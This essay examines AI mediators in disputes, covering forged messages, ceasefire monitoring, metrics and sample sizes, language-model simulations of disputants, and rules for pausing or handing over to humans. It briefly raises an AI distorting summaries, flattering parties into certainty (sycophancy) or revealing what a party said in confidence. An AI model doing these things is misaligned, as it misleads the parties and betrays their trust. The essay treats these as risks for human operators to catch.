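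**Forged messages** are already part of modern war. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly denied it. This case doesn't show that a better fake would derail talks.

An altered message can do as much harm as an invented one. In July 1870, Otto von Bismarck shortened a telegram about a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador so that it sounded like a snub, and gave it to the press. France declared war six days later, although the two countries already had many disputes. An AI summary could accidentally leave out words in a way that makes a message sound more hostile. Both sides should therefore receive the original message along with any summary, and confirm anything alarming through a second channel agreed on beforehand.

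### What AI could add to the talks

Some practical evidence supports using AI for **translation**. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders described earlier used it to hold a live discussion in three languages. In a crisis, it could let a mediator find out whether a message is urgent without waiting for an interpreter. But the peacebuilders weren't negotiating a ceasefire line, and Yun and colleagues ran their tests entirely in English.

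AI could help monitor ceasefires by searching satellite images, sound recordings and field reports for possible violations. Atalan and colleagues list this as a possible use but give no test results. Even an accurate system could raise many false alarms, because real violations may be rare compared with everything else that happens along a front line.

Suppose the system checks 10,000 events a month, such as lorries moving or loud bangs, and 20 of them are real violations. It catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It will raise about 218 alerts, of which only 18 are real. If the alerts go straight to the two armies, they will have about 200 false alerts to use as accusations against each other.

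Monitors whom both sides accept should check each alert before anyone makes an accusation. They should also publish how many alerts turned out to be false. That would make it harder for a government to treat every alert as proof of bad faith, or to dismiss a real violation as another computer error.

Chupilkin's experiment indirectly supports keeping a **record that both sides can check**, because a shared log of messages reduced attacks between its AI players. In a real crisis, a mediator could store each original message with its translation, its arrival time and the recipient's confirmation. If the two governments later argued about the frigate and the supply ship, both could see who had known about the engine trouble, and when.

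Governments don't always want such a record, however. President Kennedy helped end the Cuban missile crisis by secretly promising to remove American missiles from Turkey. When the Soviet ambassador brought a letter putting the promise in writing, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, gave it back. An AI mediator that logged every message might have made that offer impossible, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on what it will record and allow their envoys to talk without it.

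## Checking whether the mediation calms or escalates

In May, after eight trial Sundays without cars, the council asks whether the AI mediator was worth the money. The residents say everybody is politer now. The shopkeepers say they have stopped coming to meetings. To find out who is right, somebody other than the company that sells the mediator needs to have counted the same things before, during and for some months after the mediation.

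### Four things to count

The most useful measure of tone is the share of hostile messages that get a hostile reply, because those replies drive a conflict spiral. Suppose the two sides sent 40 hostile messages in their group chat in February, and 28 got a hostile reply. In April they sent 10, and 7 got a hostile reply. There are far fewer hostile messages, but the share is still 70%, so each one is as likely to start a row as it was before.

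If the mediator rewords messages, the count should include both the original messages and the reworded ones. Otherwise the operator could improve the figures just by editing more heavily. The model that scored emotions in the jersey experiment hardly matched human ratings of fear, so people from both sides should also label a sample of messages without knowing the dates.

To measure how accurately each side understands the other's views, the operator should compare each person's guess with the other side's actual answers and average the errors, not the guesses. If 15 percent of residents want the small shops gone, and half the shopkeepers guess 0 percent while half guess 30, the average guess is exactly right, but every shopkeeper is 15 points off. The operator should also survey the residents again, because if the share who want the shops gone rises to 30 percent, the shopkeepers who guessed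 30 become accurate without the mediator having achieved anything.

Checking compliance requires a list of the agreed terms, with a date and a checker for each. The high street agreement contains 17 promises, counting each Sunday's closure and each morning's van access separately and including the promise to show both groups the shops' takings. If the shopkeepers withhold the takings but all the other promises are kept, the parties have kept 94 percent of the promises but lack the figures they need to decide whether to continue.

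Incidents include shouting matches, torn-down signs and calls to the police. Raw totals can mislead because a car-free street attracts more people. Four incidents among 2,000 visitors is a higher rate than five among 4,000. A drop in incidents may also mean that the groups are avoiding each other, and with numbers this small, it may be chance. Serious incidents should be counted separately, since one arson attack matters more than ten arguments.

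People tend to call a mediator when a dispute is at its worst, so things may improve afterwards whatever the mediator does. An operator serving many towns could allow for this by drawing lots to decide which towns go first. If 40 towns apply and it can serve 20 in the spring, the 20 that wait until autumn show what happens without a mediator.

### How many disputes a test needs

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, impasses fell from 54.2 to 47.3 percent with an AI mediator. Even if the mediator caused this drop, confirming it would take a much larger experiment.

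Researchers usually aim for 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists. They also usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If *p* and *q* are the two impasse rates, the number of disputes needed in each arm of the experiment is roughly:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

The 7.85 comes from choosing 80 percent power and a 5 percent significance level. With *p* = 0.542 and *q* = 0.473, the trial needs about 820 disputes in each arm, or 1,640 in total.

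With fewer than 60 disputes in each arm, Hale and Gratch had only about one chance in nine of detecting a seven-point fall in impasses. They would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if the AI had cut impasses from 54 to about 29 percent. Their result is therefore weak evidence either way on whether AI mediators prevent walkouts.

Studies of group discussions also have to allow for members influencing each other, as in the Afghan experiment. For groups of *m* people whose answers have a within-group correlation of *r*, the sample has to be 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as large as one of independent people. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.1, that is 1 + 3 × 0.1, or 1.3. A study that needs 400 independent people would need 520, in 130 groups.

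The correction grows quickly with group size. If a researcher surveys 50 people in each of 20 towns and the correlation within towns is also 0.1, the factor is 5.9, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. Surveying more towns would help more than surveying more people in each.

The high street dispute is a single case, so even careful counting can't prove that the mediator caused the result. The council needs trials from many other disputes to choose a mediator, and its own figures to notice if this dispute is getting worse.

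### When software plays the disputants

Recruiting people for 1,640 disputes is expensive, so researchers often have language models play the parties. *From Moderation to Mediation* (Li, Alnaibari and colleagues, 2025) collected 737 Reddit threads containing flame wars, which are long exchanges of personal attacks. Twelve models assessed the arguments and wrote messages meant to calm them. Three models proposed standards for judging each thread, and one of them, GPT-5, was also among the 12 being tested. Three people checked the standards, but a language model gave the scores.

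All 12 models averaged between 7.8 and 8.4 out of ten. A model small enough to run on a phone scored 8.03, and GPT-5 scored 8.21. The judge's scores are too close together to help much in choosing a mediator, though the models may really be nearly equal.

Li and colleagues used a small model to simulate how the quarrelling users would reply to a mediator's messages, which the users themselves never saw. They report that mediation made the simulated replies less toxic but hardly less argumentative.

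AgentMediation, the system from *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, used 330 real civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court. Models played the mediator and the parties in more than 14,000 simulated mediations. The simulated parties said whether they accepted the outcome, and a model judged how far their positions had converged and how likely they were to go to court.

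Legal experts checked some of these judgements. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the model's agreement with the experts was 0.67 for the risk of a lawsuit, 0.52 for consensus and 0.36 for satisfaction. The experts agreed with each other about satisfaction no more than the model agreed with them.

Experts also compared 20 simulated mediations with human versions and usually had no preference. But real mediations are confidential, so legal experts had to reconstruct the human versions. The comparison therefore shows that the simulations resemble what lawyers expect, but not that angry people behave that way.

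When the models acting as the parties were all told to put the others' interests first, 97 percent of the mediations succeeded, but satisfaction was only 53 out of 100. The high rate of agreement mainly shows that the models followed their instructions, although people do sometimes sign agreements they dislike to keep the peace.

The most direct check is *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025), which used the same jersey quarrel as Hale and Gratch. Of the 248 pairs of people it analysed, 13 percent ended in a walkout. When models played both sides, the walkout rate was 0 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 percent for GPT-4.1 and 53 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

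Changing the model that plays the disputants can therefore change the walkout rate by 53 points, when the effect a researcher hopes to detect may be seven. Running more simulations wouldn't remove that error. The models' messages were also angrier than people's, and their anger varied less from one dispute to the next. Tests with these models might never include a disputant who stays polite for an hour and then leaves for good. Newer models may imitate people better, but researchers need to check that against human disputes before relying on them.

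Simulations are still useful for finding faults. A mediator that reveals a simulated shopkeeper's secret could also reveal a real shopkeeper's, and the operator can fix this before anybody gets hurt. But nobody yet knows whether a mediator that calms a simulated shopkeeper would calm a real one.

### Goodwill that stays on the pitch

A mediation that works well for the participants may not change anything for the rest of their group. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa tested this with Christian footballers who had fled the Islamic State. She randomly assigned each team three extra players, either all Christian or all Muslim, then ran two-month leagues.

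Mousa mostly measured what people did, and she separated behaviour towards other players from behaviour towards strangers.

| What the Christian players did | Effect of having Muslim teammates |
|---|---|
| Trained with Muslims six months later | +49 percentage points |
| Voted for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize | +26 points |
| Said they wouldn't mind joining a mixed team next season | +13 points |
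| Used a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul | No detectable effect |
| Came to a mixed social event | No detectable effect |

The players from mixed teams also blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as the other players did, although they agreed more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary.

The contrast in the table may partly reflect how demanding each act was, since voting for a player takes a moment, while eating in Mosul meant a 40-minute drive to a city the Islamic State had captured. Players on successful mixed teams did behave better towards Muslim strangers, but that finding came from an exploratory analysis. Still, friendship between a few residents and shopkeepers is poor evidence that their neighbours will get on. The council could copy Mousa's method by giving shop vouchers to residents who never met the mediator and counting how many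 use them.

### Leaders and spoilers

The head of the shopkeepers' association has to persuade members who weren't at the talks. Assouline and Trager (2015), in *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, surveyed a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza about a settlement with Israel. Approval of identical terms depended strongly on whether they were described as a negotiating defeat for the Israelis.

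A leader therefore has a reason to announce that the other side lost, but the other side will hear it too. If the shopkeepers' leader tells her members that the residents caved in, her members may approve the deal and the residents may then reject it. The mediator could ask both leaders to show each other their announcements before signing. It should also ask ordinary members what they would vote for, because a leader's confidence is weak evidence of how they will vote.

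The political scientist Stephen Stedman popularised the name *spoilers* for leaders and factions who see a negotiated peace as a threat to their power, interests or beliefs and use violence to undermine it. He argued that the right response depends on what they want. A faction with a limited grievance may stop if a peace deal addresses it, but one that wants total power will treat each concession as a chance to get more.

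In a milder version on the high street, a shopkeeper who wants to lead the association might park a van across the road on the first Sunday, hoping the row will discredit the current leader. Judged by a simple count of incidents, the mediation would seem to be failing. The record should therefore include who caused the incident, who stood to gain and how both leaders responded. If both leaders condemn it the same day, the agreement may be stronger than the count suggests.

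### Would outsiders accept a text that AI drafted?

None of the experiments described here tested whether members of rival groups who took no part in a mediation would accept an agreement drafted with AI. Related research gives reasons for both hope and doubt.

In *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues found that Israeli Jews liked a real Israeli-written plan less when they thought it came from the Palestinians. An AI's draft belongs to neither side, so it might escape this reaction. But if the shopkeepers think the residents chose the AI, they may treat its draft as the residents' own.

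People may also dislike AI being involved at all. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 1,850 Germans each read about tasks involved in running a public discussion, three done by AI and another three by humans. When AI did the work, people were about 0.15 standard deviations less willing to join and expected the discussion to be about 0.22 standard deviations worse.

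They were especially wary of AI summarising contributions and organising arguments, which is close to what an AI mediator does when drafting a joint text. People who saw large benefits in AI showed little or no such reluctance. The respondents only read descriptions, and people who use an AI mediator may come to like it. Many participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred its statements. Outsiders, however, vote without that experience. If AI sceptics are more common among the shopkeepers, those who take part in the mediation could also be unrepresentative of their group.

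Showing outsiders what a decision was based on may help. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a system that uses an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences and displays them next to the predicted support for a policy. In an experiment with 181 people, using the display made decisions seem more legitimate to participants, even though the decisions went against what they wanted. On the high street, a resident who wanted the street closed every Saturday might accept Sunday closures more readily after reading how a baker depends on Saturday's trade.

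The best test is to ask people who did not take part in the mediation. Konya and colleagues suggest having a varied group of volunteers develop the statements online, then holding the final vote among a representative sample, by telephone and in person, including people in refugee camps. An operator could also show different people the same text and attribute it to their own side, the other side, a human mediator or an AI. That would show how much of any rejection comes from the terms and how much from the stated source.

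### When to pause, hand over or stop

Each task in a mediation can go wrong in its own way, so each needs its own warning sign.

| Task | Warning sign | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the dispute | A small concession brings a bigger demand | Make the next concession conditional | Theory and historical cases |
| Staying neutral | Swapping the sides' names changes the advice | Withhold proposals until both sides approve a fix | Tests show slant; the response is judgement |
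| Private talks | People come out surer that they are right | Give the next talk to a human who asks about the other side's view | Experiments on sycophancy; the response is judgement |
| Correcting beliefs | Somebody credible disputes the survey | Repeat it with the doubters helping to write the questions | Experiments show that doubt undoes corrections; the response is judgement |
| Rewording messages | The recipient misses a threat or deadline | Send the original | Judgement |
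| Drafting | The sides answer practical questions about the text differently | Rewrite the clause before the vote | Judgement |
| Bargaining | A side can't explain why it would keep the deal in a year | Delay signing and consult absent members | Experiments show that persuasion fades; the delay is judgement |
| A crisis between states | The model interprets the same event differently when asked again | Show every answer and check through a second channel | Tests show inconsistency; the response is judgement |

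Reacting to every bad reading would be a mistake. Suppose the operator checks all eight signs each week, and each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, at least one sign will give a false alarm in about a third of weeks. If the operator reacts only when the same sign appears two weeks running, the chance of a false alarm in any two-week period falls to about 2 percent.

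The operator should pause the AI at once if it reveals something a party said in confidence, changes the meaning of a threat or promise, or passes on a message that may be forged. The operator should also pause it if anyone changes the model or its instructions without both sides' consent. For slower signs, such as more hostile replies than before the mediation, it is reasonable to pause after two bad weeks. During a pause, the parties can still send each other messages in their own words.

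A human should take over when somebody threatens violence, when the sides dispute the AI's neutrality, when a party asks for a person, or when the AI has proposed several packages and can't explain why one side keeps refusing. The human needs to be ready beforehand, because in an armed crisis, switching off the AI without a replacement could cut the only line of communication between the two sides just when they need it.

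The mediation should end if either side withdraws, if the agreed deadline passes without progress, or if there is good evidence that one side is using the talks to prepare an attack. It should also end if hostility keeps rising after a human has taken over and the mediation seems to be the cause. An attack by a spoiler shouldn't end the talks automatically, because then any spoiler could stop them by attacking. The leaders should first have a chance to condemn the attack and show that they still want an agreement.

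Stopping can also do harm. Konya and colleagues weighed the risk that their dialogue would backfire against the risk of doing nothing, and an operator should make the same comparison before ending talks. None of the experiments tested these rules for pausing, handing over and ending, so they rest on judgement. Both sides should agree on them before the first message, while neither knows whom a rule will favour. If the mediation ends, the operator should tell both sides at the same time, give them the name of a person they can call, and delete the private notes as agreed.
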